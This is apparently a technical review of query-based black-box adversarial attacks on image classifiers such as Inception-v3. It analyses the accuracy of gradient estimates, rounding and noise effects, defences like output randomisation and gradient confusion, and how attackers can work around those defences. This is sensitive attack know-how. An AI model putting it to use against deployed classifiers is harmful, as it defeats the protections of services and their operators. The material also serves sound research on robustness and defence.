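With 128 measurements on a full-size image, the results from coordinates and from random directions differ by one part in 2,000. Coordinates have a clear advantage only when the number of measurements approaches $d$, the number of coordinates. Measuring all $d$ coordinates gives the whole gradient, whereas $d$ random directions overlap and achieve about half the progress.

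The number of queries per measurement matters more. With $q+1$ queries for $q$ directions, AutoZOOM's progress per query, in units of $\|a\|^2/(2Ld)$, is about 0.5 for $q=1$, 0.8 for $q=4$ and close to 1 for larger values, as long as $q$ stays far below $d$. Averaging over more directions is better than taking more steps only because the directions share a base query, which can at most double the progress per query. ZOO's central differences also give 0.5. According to this theory, one ZOO iteration of 256 queries should make as much progress as 128 AutoZOOM iterations with $q=1$. The theory therefore does not explain AutoZOOM's much lower measured query counts. One possible explanation is the small step size that Tu and colleagues gave ZOO on MNIST.

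The guarantee is pessimistic because $L$ is the strongest curvature in any direction, while a random direction usually meets only average curvature. On a quadratic loss with curvatures $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, none of them negative, the best fixed step along one random direction lowers the loss by about

$$\frac{\|a\|^2}{2\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

provided no single curvature dominates the sum. Moving one random coordinate does about as well if the coordinates have similar curvatures. The sum can be far smaller than $Ld$ when only a few directions are strongly curved. An extreme case is $f=\tfrac12(x_1+\dots+x_d)^2$, which curves in one direction only. There the approximation no longer holds, but a direct calculation shows that a single random direction with the best fixed step removes a third of the loss on average, for any large $d$.

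Real attacks also succeed with fewer measurements than $d$ would suggest. In untargeted tests on Inception-v3, ZO-AdaMM and its competitors first succeeded after 112 to 240 iterations of ten directions each. That is 1,120 to 2,400 slopes, less than 1% of the number of input values. Either the loss has few strongly curved directions, or a small part of the possible decrease in loss is enough to change a label.

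Tu and colleagues justify searching fewer variables by citing worst-case convergence bounds proportional to $\sqrt{d/T}$, where $d$ is the number of variables and $T$ is the number of iterations. Cutting the variables from 268,203 to 3,072 therefore reduces the iterations needed to reach a given bound by a factor of about 87. The actual reduction depends on how much the loss curves in each space and on whether the smaller space contains a good perturbation.

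### What an accurate gradient costs

Some optimisation methods, such as line search, need a much better estimate than AutoZOOM's. A line search tries a step along the estimate and shortens it until the loss falls enough. In *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization*, Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues (2019) proved that such a search converges at essentially the usual rate, up to a limit set by noise, if the estimate always lies within half the gradient's length of the true gradient. This condition requires a relative squared error below 0.25, whereas AutoZOOM's is 0.999996.

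Finite differences along all $d$ coordinates can meet this condition with $d$ measurements, provided the noise is small compared with the gradient. Random directions need several times as many. With $b=d$, their mean squared error is exactly $(d-1)/q$, which reaches 0.25 only at $q=4(d-1)$. With the best scale $b^*$, reaching 0.25 takes $3(d-1)$ directions, or about 805,000 on a full-size image.

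The reason is that averaging uses the measured slopes inefficiently. If the gradient is again (3, 4), the slopes along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are 3 and 5. These give two equations that determine the gradient exactly. The first component is 3, and $0.6\times3+0.8\,a_2=5$ gives $a_2=4$. The averaging formula with $b=2$ instead gives (6, 4), because the two directions overlap and it counts part of the first component twice. Solving the equations, which Berahas and colleagues call linear interpolation, uses the same three queries. The two methods agree when the directions are perpendicular.

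Their general bounds are much looser than the exact error. With 3,072 variables, about 1.15 million Gaussian directions or 890,000 sphere directions are provably enough for a 90% chance of meeting the condition, and at least 4,500 Gaussian directions are provably necessary. The 2019 paper had given $2d/(\theta^2\delta)$ as the number required, where $\theta$ is the permitted relative error and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. That would be $80d$ here. The later paper treats such bounds as sufficient and says their dependence on $\delta$ is probably too pessimistic.

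In simulations, Berahas and colleagues estimated the gradient of a linear function of $d = 32$ variables 10,000 times for each of several values of $q$, the number of random directions. With 128 Gaussian directions, four per variable, the error was less than half the gradient's length only about half the time. This agrees with the exact relative mean squared error for Gaussian directions, $(d+1)/q$, which gives a typical error of 0.51 times the gradient's length. With one direction, the error was never smaller than the gradient's length.

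The 2019 paper concluded that random directions offer no theoretical or practical advantage in standard methods such as line search. In its tests on reinforcement learning tasks, Gaussian directions also did significantly worse than perpendicular ones. But coordinates are not necessarily the best perpendicular set. According to the paper, earlier work on these tasks had found randomly rotated sets more effective in practice.

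These results don't count against AutoZOOM as an attack, because it isn't designed to meet the accuracy condition. Berahas and colleagues note that an optimiser can work with two evaluations per step if it takes about $d$ times as many steps, each about $d$ times smaller. The total number of evaluations is of the same order as with full finite differences, which is consistent with the near-tie between coordinates and random directions. Their analysis also assumes a smooth underlying function and known limits on its curvature and noise, none of which an attacker has. Their test function for gradient accuracy had 20 variables by default.

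### Reusing old queries

If the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance, $q$ slopes determine only its component in the space that the $q$ directions span. On average this component has $q/d$ of the gradient's squared length, so no estimate built from the slopes alone can have an expected squared cosine with the gradient above $q/d$. Any further gain must come from earlier queries or from an assumption about the loss.

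Adam's momentum already reuses earlier queries. The running average $M$ gives the latest estimate a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and so on. The squares of these weights add up to 1/19, so if the gradient has hardly changed in the meantime, $M$ is about as accurate as an average over 19 directions. On a full-size image, this raises the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient from 0.002 to 0.008 without extra queries.

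ZoAR, the method introduced in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, reuses the loss values themselves. It stores the values $y$ and directions $u$ from the last $N$ iterations, with $K$ queries in each, and estimates the gradient from all of them:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{NK-1}\sum\frac{y-\bar y}{\mu}\,u$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference interval, and $\bar y$, the mean of the stored values, replaces the loss at the current image. The idea comes from REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts a typical reward, called a baseline, from each observed reward to reduce the variance. The paper proves that the ordinary finite difference along Gaussian directions is a case of REINFORCE with $f(x)$ as the baseline, and that for directions on a sphere the ideal baseline is the average loss around the stored images.

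On a smooth, noise-free loss with a short interval, though, the loss at the current image is already very close to that average. Without stored values from earlier iterations, the averaged baseline then saves no queries. An ordinary estimate obtains $K$ slopes from $K+1$ queries. ZoAR needs no base query, but subtracting the mean of its $K$ values leaves only $K-1$ independent differences.

Old values also introduce error because the loss has changed since they were measured. Suppose the loss falls by 0.01 from one image to the next, $\mu$ is 0.001, and the gradient has length 1. With $N=2$, the mean lies halfway between the two loss levels, so every stored value is off by 0.005. Dividing by $\mu$ turns this into a false slope of 5, while the true slope along a Gaussian direction is typically about 1. In the paper's error bound, one term falls in proportion to $1/(NK)$, while another, which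 reflects this error, grows with the square of the ratio of the optimiser's step size to $\mu$. With AutoZOOM's interval of $1/d$ and a step size of 0.002, that ratio would be about 540 on a full-size image. ZoAR therefore needs a wider interval or much smaller steps. Momentum avoids this error because it stores slopes, each measured against the loss at its own image.

The paper tested ZoAR with an attack on a convolutional network for MNIST. The table gives the number of iterations to the first success, averaged over five runs. R-AdaZO is a variant of Adam that squares the running average $M$ instead of the raw gradient estimates. When the estimates are mostly noise, this makes the denominator of the update smaller and the steps longer.

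| Update rule | Ordinary estimate | Averaged baseline only | ZoAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-AdaMM | 6,530 | 3,260 | 1,100 |
| R-AdaZO | 2,330 | 1,240 | 856 |

The averaged baseline alone roughly halved the number of iterations. This is hard to explain if the interval was short, so it may have been wide enough for curvature to matter. The attack was also slow for MNIST. ZoAR took 856 iterations under its better update rule, while AutoZOOM in its best setting needed an average of 612 queries to first succeed. The comparison is rough because the networks and attack settings differed, but part of the speed-up may have come from improving on a weak attack. On artificial functions with 10,000 variables, ZoAR with $N=6$ was 8 to 16 times faster than the ordinary estimate.

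In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026) extended the same two techniques to curvature. Their method, ZoVH, estimates the Hessian from the stored values by replacing $u$ in the sum with the table of products $u_iu_j$, and $\mu$ with $\mu^2$. A full-size image has 72 billion such products, but the attacker never has to form the full table. Because the estimate combines only $NK$ directions, the attacker can compute an approximate Newton step from those directions and their dot products. The attacker uses the same queries to estimate both the gradient and the curvature, and a correction removes the bias this causes.

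Curvature is much harder to estimate than slope. For a noise-free loss, Qiu and colleagues' bound on the variance of the curvature estimate grows roughly with the cube of $d$ and is inversely proportional to the number of queries. In tests on functions of 5,000 variables, using the averaged baseline reduced the error of the estimated Hessian by a factor of 3.4 to 8 compared with random central differences, and reusing stored queries reduced it further. On four artificial functions, ZoVH converged 22 times faster on average than the ordinary random-direction method. The attack test again used a small MNIST network. A ReLU network's logits have no curvature except at kinks, so curvature estimates can help an attack only if the finite-difference interval is wide enough to span many kinks.

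### Modelling the gradient

*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) fits a Gaussian process to all the queries made so far. This statistical model assumes that the losses at nearby images are correlated and that the correlation fades with distance. It uses the observed losses to estimate the gradient at the current image and the uncertainty of that estimate in every direction. Old queries remain useful, and the model automatically gives them less weight as the image moves away from them.

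The attack alternates between measuring and moving:

1. Choose five queries, one after another, each at the point that should reduce the total uncertainty about the gradient most. The attacker can calculate this reduction in advance because it depends on where he queries and not on the loss he finds there.
2. Find the direction with the largest expected decrease, given that the loss decreases at all. Take a step, query the new image, update the model and repeat, for at most 30 steps.

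An earlier method chose the direction most likely to lower the loss. Suwandi and Yin objected that this ignores how much the loss falls. If the slope along one direction has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the slope along another has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, each direction has a 97.7% chance of lowering the loss, but the expected decrease is ten times larger along the first.

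Their own rule has the opposite weakness. It ignores what happens when the loss rises, so it favors uncertain directions. A direction with an average slope of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 2.4, while the near-certain slope of −2 scores 2.1. GRAPE would therefore choose the first, although it is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. Suwandi and Yin consider this useful exploration, and because the attack queries each new image, it at least learns when a step raises the loss.

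Five measurements alone can't reveal much about 784 slopes. If all slopes were equally uncertain and unrelated in the model, each query could remove at most 1/784 of the total uncertainty, and five could remove at most about 0.6%. GRAPE's advantage must come largely from the queries it makes while moving and from the model's assumptions. It fits a separate distance scale to each variable, which lets it concentrate on the variables that seem to affect the loss most.

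The test attacks were untargeted, with an L∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 (51 brightness levels) on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 attack searched 1,024 variables, one per pixel, although the images have three colour channels. The table gives the average number of queries to the first success for GRAPE, random search and NEST-BO, the best competitor, which also models curvature.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
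|---|---|---|
| GRAPE | 216 | 341 |
| NEST-BO | 719 | 1,123 |
| Random search | 1,971 | 3,222 |

Random search succeeded within a few thousand queries, so an attack could be quite inaccurate and still succeed within these limits. Suwandi and Yin compared GRAPE only with random search and other methods that model the loss, not with finite-difference attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues' single-step attack with groups of eight pixels used 196 queries on MNIST but failed on 38.5% of images. Their ten-step version succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images within a limit of eight brightness levels, less than a sixth of GRAPE's limit, but used up to 7,680 queries.

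## Difference interval, rounding and noisy scores

A random-direction estimate is mostly noise even when the losses are exact. In practice, the losses also contain errors from rounding or from noise that a defender adds. Finite differences divide these errors by the interval, so an interval ten times smaller makes their effect on the estimate ten times larger. A wider interval reduces this effect but adds more error from the loss function's curvature.

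### Balancing the two errors

Suppose every loss the attacker computes lies within $\varepsilon_f$ of its true value. Berahas and colleagues give these upper bounds on the error of a full coordinate-wise gradient:

$$\text{forward: }\sqrt d\left(\frac{Lh}{2}+\frac{2\varepsilon_f}{h}\right)\qquad\text{central: }\sqrt d\left(\frac{Mh^2}{6}+\frac{\varepsilon_f}{h}\right)$$

As before, $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes, and $M$ limits how fast the second derivatives change. The bracketed expressions bound the error of a single slope.

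For forward differences, the two terms are equal at $h=2\sqrt{\varepsilon_f/L}$, which also minimizes their sum. For central differences, they are equal at $h=\sqrt[3]{6\varepsilon_f/M}$, while their sum is smallest at $h=\sqrt[3]{3\varepsilon_f/M}$. The bounds at these two values of $h$ differ by only 6%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

According to Berahas and colleagues, several extra evaluations are enough to estimate $\varepsilon_f$. The attacker still has to guess $L$ or $M$, and overestimating either one makes the optimisation stall earlier. When the gradient is small enough, no interval guarantees a useful estimate.

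### Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic

Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about $9.5\times10^{-7}$ apart. Storing a loss near 12, where the bagel attack started, therefore causes an error of up to $4.8\times10^{-7}$. At ZOO's interval of 0.0001, the slope can be off by

$$\frac{4.8\times10^{-7}}{0.0001}=0.0048,$$

or 0.4% of a slope of 1.2. If $M=100$, the best interval would be about 0.0024, and the error bound would fall to 0.0003. ZOO's interval is smaller than it needs to be, but the slope is still accurate enough to use.

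Rounding error has a larger relative effect on smaller slopes. The bagel attack lowered the loss by 12 with a perturbation of length 3.4, so the gradient must have had an average length of about 3.5 along the straight line between the two images. With 268,203 input values, the typical slope for each value was 0.007, not much above the possible rounding error. ZOO's slopes were steeper because it searched fewer variables, each affecting many pixels.

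The curvature estimate counts the middle loss twice and divides by $h^2$, so its rounding error can reach

$$\frac{4\times4.8\times10^{-7}}{(0.0001)^2}\approx190.$$

Where the attack loss is linear, the true curvature is 2, but rounded losses near 12 can only give curvature estimates in steps of about 95. An estimate of 95 would shrink Newton's move to about a fiftieth of its proper size, and a negative estimate would trigger an ordinary gradient step. This may be one reason Newton's method did worse than Adam, but that is an inference. Chen and colleagues mention limited numerical precision but don't test its effect on Newton's method. They also compared the two methods on small images, whose losses may have been lower. For losses between 4 and 8, the possible error is half as large.

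AutoZOOM's interval, $\beta=1/d$, would be far too small for a search over a full-size image in 32-bit arithmetic. The whole step would be 0.0000037 long, or about $7\times10^{-9}$ for each input value. Most values above an eighth of full brightness would round back to their original values. With a gradient of length 1, the loss would also change by only about $7\times10^{-9}$, less than a hundredth of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 12. With 3,072 variables, an interval of 1/3,072 would change the loss by about six such gaps for the same gradient length.

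### Eight-bit images

Ordinary image files store only whole brightness levels, and one level (1/255, or 0.0039) is about 39 times ZOO's interval. If a service accepts only such files, both of ZOO's first queries for any coordinate round to the original image. The estimated slope is then zero, so Adam never changes the image.

If an earlier update has left a value somewhere between two levels, the two queries round to different levels about 5% of the time. The estimated slope is then about 20 times too large. In the other 95% of cases, it is zero.

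An attacker can avoid this problem by moving values by at least one whole level. With $M=100$ and $h=1/255$, the curvature error of a central difference is at most 0.00026, so the wider interval adds little error when the loss is smooth. Random directions also make the change in loss much easier to detect, because moving every value of an Inception-v3 image up or down by one level typically changes the loss 518 times as much as moving a single typical value.

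The attack must also still work after the finished image is rounded to whole pixel levels. Carlini and Wagner optimised real-valued pixels, rounded the result and, where necessary, repaired the attack with a greedy search over nearby whole-level images. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked after rounding. Rounding rarely changed the outcome of a fast gradient sign attack that moves values by 0.1, but their own perturbations were small enough for it to matter.

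ZOO's untargeted CIFAR-10 perturbations are similarly small, with an average L2 norm of 0.20. If rounding errors were random, rounding an image's 3,072 values would add an error with an L2 norm of 0.06, and any change below half a level would disappear. With $\kappa=0$, the new label barely leads in the finished image, so even a small error can restore the original label. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) found the problem far more serious than researchers had assumed. The paper's alternative method, which searches whole-number pixel values directly, succeeded in close to 100% of attacks and significantly outperformed both ZOO and AutoZOOM.

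### Rounded scores and models with steps

Many services also round the scores they return. "Grand piano" started at 0.000006 in the bagel attack, and a service reporting four decimals would return 0.0000 until that score rose more than eightfold. Chen and colleagues define $\log 0$ as $-\infty$, so the attack loss becomes infinite at both queried images and the difference between the two losses is undefined. Replacing zero with a tiny constant avoids the error but gives a slope of zero.

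An untargeted attack on the same image can start, because the highest-scoring rival class, "guillotine", has a score of 0.0115. Rounding that score to four decimals shifts its logarithm by up to 0.0043. The estimated slope could therefore be off by more than 40 at $h=0.0001$ and by 1.1 at $h=1/255$, where the error is nearly as large as the slope of 1.2 in the earlier example. Submitting the same image again doesn't help, because the service returns the same rounded score.

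Chen and colleagues note that ZOO can in principle attack classifiers other than neural networks, provided they take the same kind of input and return scores. Some of these classifiers have scores that change in steps even without rounding. A decision tree compares input values with thresholds, so its scores stay constant until a value crosses one. An ensemble of many trees has more steps, but its scores are still constant between them.

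Take a pixel at 0.50 and a tree with a threshold at 0.53, above which the attack loss drops from 2.0 to 1.8. With $h=0.0001$, both queries fall on the same side and the slope is zero. With $h=0.05$, they fall on opposite sides:

$$\frac{1.8-2.0}{0.1}=-2$$

The attacker now knows to brighten the pixel, and four steps of 0.01 take it past the threshold. If the threshold were at 0.50005, the tiny interval would span it, but the estimated slope would be −1,000. Wider intervals average over such jumps in the loss, which usually makes them better for predicting the effect of a large move, but changes on opposite sides can cancel out. If the loss also dropped to 1.8 below 0.46, the wide interval would give a slope of zero, although moving in either direction would lower the loss.

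### Independent noise

Random noise differs from rounding in that the attacker can average it away. Suppose each computed loss contains independent noise with variance $s^2$. The difference between two losses has noise variance $2s^2$, and dividing by $2h$ gives the slope a variance of

$$\frac{2s^2}{4h^2}=\frac{s^2}{2h^2}.$$

The standard deviation is about $7{,}071s$ at $h=0.0001$ and $180s$ at $h=1/255$. With $s=0.001$, a noise level no ordinary user would notice, the standard deviations are about 7.1 and 0.18.

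To measure a slope of 1.2 to within about 10%, the attacker has to repeat the pair of queries and average the results until the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.12. This takes 3,472 pairs, or 6,944 queries, for one input value at the smaller interval, but only three pairs at the larger one. The number of repetitions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the interval, so an attacker facing noise should widen the interval before averaging.

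### Adding noise to the scores

A defender can exploit this magnification. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) added independent Gaussian noise to every score before returning it. They tested the defence against ZOO and the NES attack, averaging success rates over 100 images and 30 runs. ZOO's success rate dropped sharply even at a noise variance of about $10^{-6}$, and the networks' test accuracy was unaffected up to a variance of $10^{-4}$.

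The NES attack on ImageNet was harder to stop:

| Noise variance | NES success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.0576 | 1% |

Each NES query changes all values at once and so changes the scores more than a ZOO query does, which probably explains why NES withstood more noise.

Adding enough noise to the scores to stop NES probably lowers the classifier's accuracy. At a variance of 0.01, the noise moves each score by about 0.1, and the largest of 999 such noise values is typically 0.32. An image whose correct label scores below about a third would therefore often get a wrong label, even if all the other scores were close to zero. The published formula understates the risk of a wrong label because it divides the top score's lead by a variance instead of a standard deviation. For a lead of 0.1 over a single rival, it gives a risk of about one in 3.5 million instead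 of the correct 24%.

Khan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. These attackers averaged 10, 50 or 100 samples and ran twice as many iterations. Averaging didn't improve ZOO's success rate, but it let a white-box attacker overcome the noise.

The interval $h$ explains much of this difference. With a noise variance of $10^{-6}$, the logarithm of the guillotine's score has a standard deviation of about 0.09. ZOO's central difference turns this into an error of about 600 in the slope. Averaging 100 samples reduces the error to about 60, which is still 50 times a slope of 1.2. Backpropagation doesn't divide by $h$, so a white-box attacker's gradient is far less noisy even before averaging.

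Khan and colleagues also argue that some error would remain even after unlimited averaging, because the logarithm is curved and noise shifts its average. This is true if the attacker averages losses. If the attacker averages the scores before taking the logarithm, the shift shrinks along with the noise.

*Output Randomization* (2021), the follow-up by Park, Khan and colleagues, kept ZOO's interval at 0.0001 for the main experiments and reported that the defence could reduce ZOO's success rate to 0%. Raising the interval helped ZOO slightly against the noise but sharply reduced its success on the undefended MNIST network, so a wider interval has a drawback, at least for an attack that changes one pixel at a time. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) proposes a similar defence and concedes that an attacker can in theory average out the noise by repeating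 queries many times.

### Adding noise to the image

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) instead adds noise to the input, perturbing every submitted image by $\nu$ times a fresh Gaussian vector before the network classifies it. To a first approximation, this changes the loss by a random amount with standard deviation $\nu\|a\|$, where $a$ is the gradient. An attacker who moves the image by $h$ times a Gaussian vector typically changes the loss by $h\|a\|$. Both changes are proportional to $\|a\|$, so the defence depends on the ratio $\nu/h$.

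For central differences along random directions, the noise multiplies the number of queries needed for an equally accurate gradient by about

$$1+\frac{\nu^2}{2h^2}.$$

That is 1.5 when the defender's noise equals the attacker's interval and 51 when the noise is ten times as large. Qin and colleagues' worst-case bound on the number of queries is proportional to $(\nu/h+0.71)^2$, so it rises by a factor of 5.8 between no noise and $\nu=h$. In their tests, the NES attack almost never failed when $\nu$ and $h$ were both 0.01, so small noise alone is a weak defence.

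ZOO would do much worse because the attacker's signal comes from only one of the 268,203 input values, while all of them contribute noise. With $\nu=0.01$ and $h=0.0001$, the noise in a typical slope estimate would be about 37,000 times the slope itself.

The attacker can enlarge $h$ only up to a point. When Qin and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rate of NES under an L∞ limit rose from 5.1% to 22.8%. The rate for Bandit, the attack from *Prior Convictions* that carries gradient information from one step to the next, rose from 5.0% to 25.7%. A defender could therefore defeat the attack with noise larger than any interval that still works, but the noise also lowers the network's accuracy on ordinary images. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on noisy images to reduce that loss.

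Repeating queries is often a poor use of a fixed query budget. If the attacker queries each pair of images $M$ times, the factor becomes $M+\nu^2/(2h^2)$. When $\nu=h$, querying each pair ten times instead of once raises the factor from 1.5 to 10.5. Using the same number of queries on new random directions averages out the noise just as well and also reduces the variance from the directions themselves.

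This calculation covers attacks that add up many gradient estimates. An attack that accepts or rejects each change after a single comparison benefits more from repeating queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested averages of 5 and 10 queries on two CIFAR-10 networks and found that averaging could weaken randomised defences even with the total held at 1,000 queries. The paper's defence, which adds noise to the network's internal features, still did better than the alternatives, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

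### Bending the gradient without noise

Averaging doesn't help against an error that is the same every time. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) use this in a defence described in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. For each image, their program calculates how the network's logits depend on the input, then searches for altered scores whose implied gradient points as far as possible from the true one. The absolute changes to the scores can sum to at most 0.5, and the top label always stays the same, so accuracy doesn't fall. On ImageNet, the program optimises only 20 of the 1,000 scores to save time.

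The attacks were untargeted and ran on 1,000 images per dataset, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The table shows the success rates on a CIFAR-10 network. Random scaling multiplies the logits by a random number, and AAA reshapes the loss so that it locally slopes the wrong way. The Sign attack estimates only the signs of the gradient.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Bandit, L2 | Bandit, L∞ | Square, L∞ | Sign, L∞ |
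|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.7% | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Input noise | 1% | 11.6% | 41.5% | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Noise on logits | 0.6% | 12.5% | 47.7% | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Random scaling | 0% | 4.2% | 25.1% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| AAA | 0.1% | 3.3% | 38.1% | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 0.9% | 28.1% | 30.7% | 14.5% |

Gradient confusion also worked on ImageNet, though it wasn't always the best defense. On ViT-B/16, a transformer network, it reduced the success rate of Square Attack under the L∞ limit from 97.9% to 33.8%, while AAA reduced it to 26.7%. Javeri and colleagues didn't test ZOO or AutoZOOM. The most similar attack they tested was Bandit, which also relies on finite differences.

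The method makes the scores less accurate and takes about 15% more computing time. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the scores added up to 0.58 per image on average, compared with 0.11 for input noise and 0.33 for random scaling. The 0.58 average exceeds the limit of 0.5, presumably because the program rescales the scores and restores the top label after the optimisation. The changes don't affect users who need only the label, but they noticeably distort the probabilities for users who rely on them.

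The tests against adaptive attackers are less convincing. Javeri and colleagues adapted Square Attack in two ways on ViT-B/16. One version averaged ten responses per image, and the other, Pendulum, tried to detect and exploit patterns in the defence, for example by reversing direction when progress stalled. The better of the two succeeded on 30.1% of images against gradient confusion, 36.2% against random scaling and 40.5% against AAA. Gradient confusion is deterministic, so the ten responses are identical and averaging them only wastes nine queries. Only Pendulum was a real test of gradient confusion, and it didn't target the way this defence alters the scores.

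The measured angles also only partly explain the mechanism. On ten ImageNet images, the average angle between the exposed and the true gradient ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, often near 50°. A small step 50° off the true gradient still makes 64% of the progress of an equally long step along it. An attacker who keeps querying should therefore still make progress, unless the altered scores also jump between nearby images and so spoil the finite differences. Javeri and colleagues criticise noise defences because an attacker can overcome them with more queries, but their own tests stopped at 1,000 queries per image, fewer than ZOO uses in four iterations.

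## Searching low-resolution perturbations in stages

On a full-size Inception-v3 image, an attacker who measures a few directions per step learns almost nothing about the gradient's 268,203 entries. ZOO reduces this problem by optimising a smaller set of $d'$ variables, $y$, and turning them into a full-size perturbation $D(y)$:

$$\min_y\; \|D(y)\|_2^2+c\,f(x_0+D(y),t)\quad\text{with } x_0+D(y)\in[0,1]^d$$

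The original image keeps its full resolution, and only the perturbation is restricted to outputs of $D$. The search starts at $y=0$, which leaves the image unchanged.

### Resizing, waves and tiles

Chen and colleagues let $y$ be a small image of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers and enlarged it to 299 × 299 × 3 by bilinear interpolation. This sets each pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest grid values, with more weight on the closer ones. Suppose a pixel lies among four grid values, a quarter of the way from left to right and halfway down. If the upper two values are 0 and 0.04 and the lower two are 0.08 and 0.04, interpolation gives 0.01 on the top edge and 0.07 on the bottom edge, and the pixel changes by their average, 0.04.

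Neighbouring grid points are about 9.3 pixels apart, so each grid value affects about 350 pixels in its colour channel. The slope of the loss with respect to a grid value is the weighted sum of those pixels' slopes. This sum would typically be six times as large as a single pixel's slope if the pixel slopes were unrelated, and 87 times as large if they were all equal, so rounding errors matter less in either case.

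A discrete cosine transform, which Chen and colleagues mention as an alternative, builds the perturbation from waves instead. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, kept only the longest waves. For one colour channel with $n$ pixels per side and $m$ waves in each direction,

$$D(y)_{i_1,i_2}=\sum_{j_1=0}^{m-1}\sum_{j_2=0}^{m-1}N_{j_1}N_{j_2}\,y_{j_1,j_2}\cos\frac{\pi(i_1+\frac12)j_1}{n}\cos\frac{\pi(i_2+\frac12)j_2}{n},$$

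where the pixel indices start at 0, $N_0=\sqrt{1/n}$ and every other $N_j$ is $\sqrt{2/n}$. With $n=299$ and $m=32$ there are again 3,072 variables, and the shortest wave repeats about every 19 pixels. The wave patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, so $D(y)$ has the same L2 norm as $y$. Each coefficient affects the whole image, however, so ZOO's map of important regions can't tell the attacker which coefficients to measure.

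In the Bandit attack, Ilyas and colleagues used tiles, giving all the pixels in a 6 × 6 square one shared value per colour channel, which leaves about 7,500 variables. Tiling is a way of grouping coordinates that puts neighbours in the same group. Tiles don't overlap, so their patterns are also perpendicular, and dividing each by 6 gives it length 1. Bilinear patterns overlap, so random grid values produce rather smooth perturbations, in which the broadest patterns are about three times as strong as those that alternate from one grid point to the next.

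### When a smaller space saves queries

Treat $D$ as a matrix with $d'$ perpendicular columns of length 1, and let $a$ be the full-size gradient of the loss. The gradient with respect to $y$ is then $D^\top a$. The share of the squared gradient that the smaller space captures is

$$\rho=\frac{\|D^\top a\|^2}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, derived the accuracy of a random-direction estimate for directions drawn from any distribution of unit vectors. Let $C$ be the average of $uu^\top$ over that distribution. With exact slopes and the best scale, the estimate recovers this fraction of the squared gradient:

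$$\frac{(a^\top Ca)^2}{\|a\|^2\left[\left(1-\frac1q\right)a^\top C^2a+\frac1q\,a^\top Ca\right]}$$

If all directions in the full space are equally likely, $C$ is the identity matrix divided by $d$, and the fraction is $q/(q+d-1)$, the squared cosine found earlier. If the attacker draws directions only from the smaller space, $C=DD^\top/d'$. Then $a^\top Ca=\rho\|a\|^2/d'$ and $a^\top C^2a=\rho\|a\|^2/d'^2$, which gives

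$$\frac{\rho\,q}{q+d'-1}.$$

On a smooth loss, this is also the fraction of an exact gradient step's guaranteed progress that remains. Both searches use the same number of queries per step, so the gain in progress per query is

$$\rho\,\frac{q+d-1}{q+d'-1}\approx\rho\,\frac{d}{d'}\quad\text{while } q\ll d'.$$

Reduction pays when $\rho>d'/d$. For the 3,072-variable space, that means capturing more than 1.15% of the squared gradient. If the space captures 20%, the gain is

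$$0.2\times\frac{268{,}203}{3{,}072}\approx17.5,$$

so each query achieves about 17 times as much.

A space chosen without regard to the gradient captures $d'/d$ of it on average, which is exactly the break-even share. Using fewer variables therefore helps only if the loss is unusually sensitive to them.

When $\rho$ exceeds $d'/d$, an attacker who uses one direction at a time should draw every direction from the smaller space. Directions inside that space have an expected squared cosine of $\rho/d'$ with the gradient, and those outside it have $(1-\rho)/(d-d')$. The first value is then larger, and mixing the two kinds of direction gives a value in between. When the attacker uses more directions at a time (larger $q$), a mixture can be better. Cheng and colleagues use a mixture to bias random directions towards the gradient of a network that the attacker owns.

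The gain shrinks as the estimates become more accurate. With $\rho=20\%$, it is 16.9 for 100 directions and 8.8 for 3,072. Beyond about 63,000 directions per step, the full space is better, because the attacker can measure parts of the gradient that the smaller space leaves out. ZOO's coordinate-wise estimates follow the same rule, since exact measurements of $B$ random variables capture $\rho B/d'$ of the squared gradient in the smaller space and $B/d$ in the full one.

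### What the 17-fold gain assumes

The calculation assumes perpendicular columns of equal length, which tiles and waves have but bilinear patterns don't. It also uses the same worst-case curvature $L$ in both spaces. The loss can't curve more strongly than $L$ in the smaller space, so the guarantee holds, but actual progress depends more on average curvature. On the quadratic loss considered earlier, the gain from one random direction is about

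$$\frac{\text{share of the squared gradient in the smaller space}}{\text{share of the total curvature in the smaller space}}.$$

A space with 20% of the squared gradient gives a fourfold gain if it has 5% of the curvature, but no gain if it has 20%. Networks that respond strongly to smooth patterns may well have more of their curvature in such a space, so a 17-fold gain is probably too optimistic for a real attack.

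The attacker also has to take longer steps to get the full benefit. If every step moves the image the same short distance, progress is proportional to the cosine instead of its square, and the gain is only the square root of 17.5, or about 4.2.

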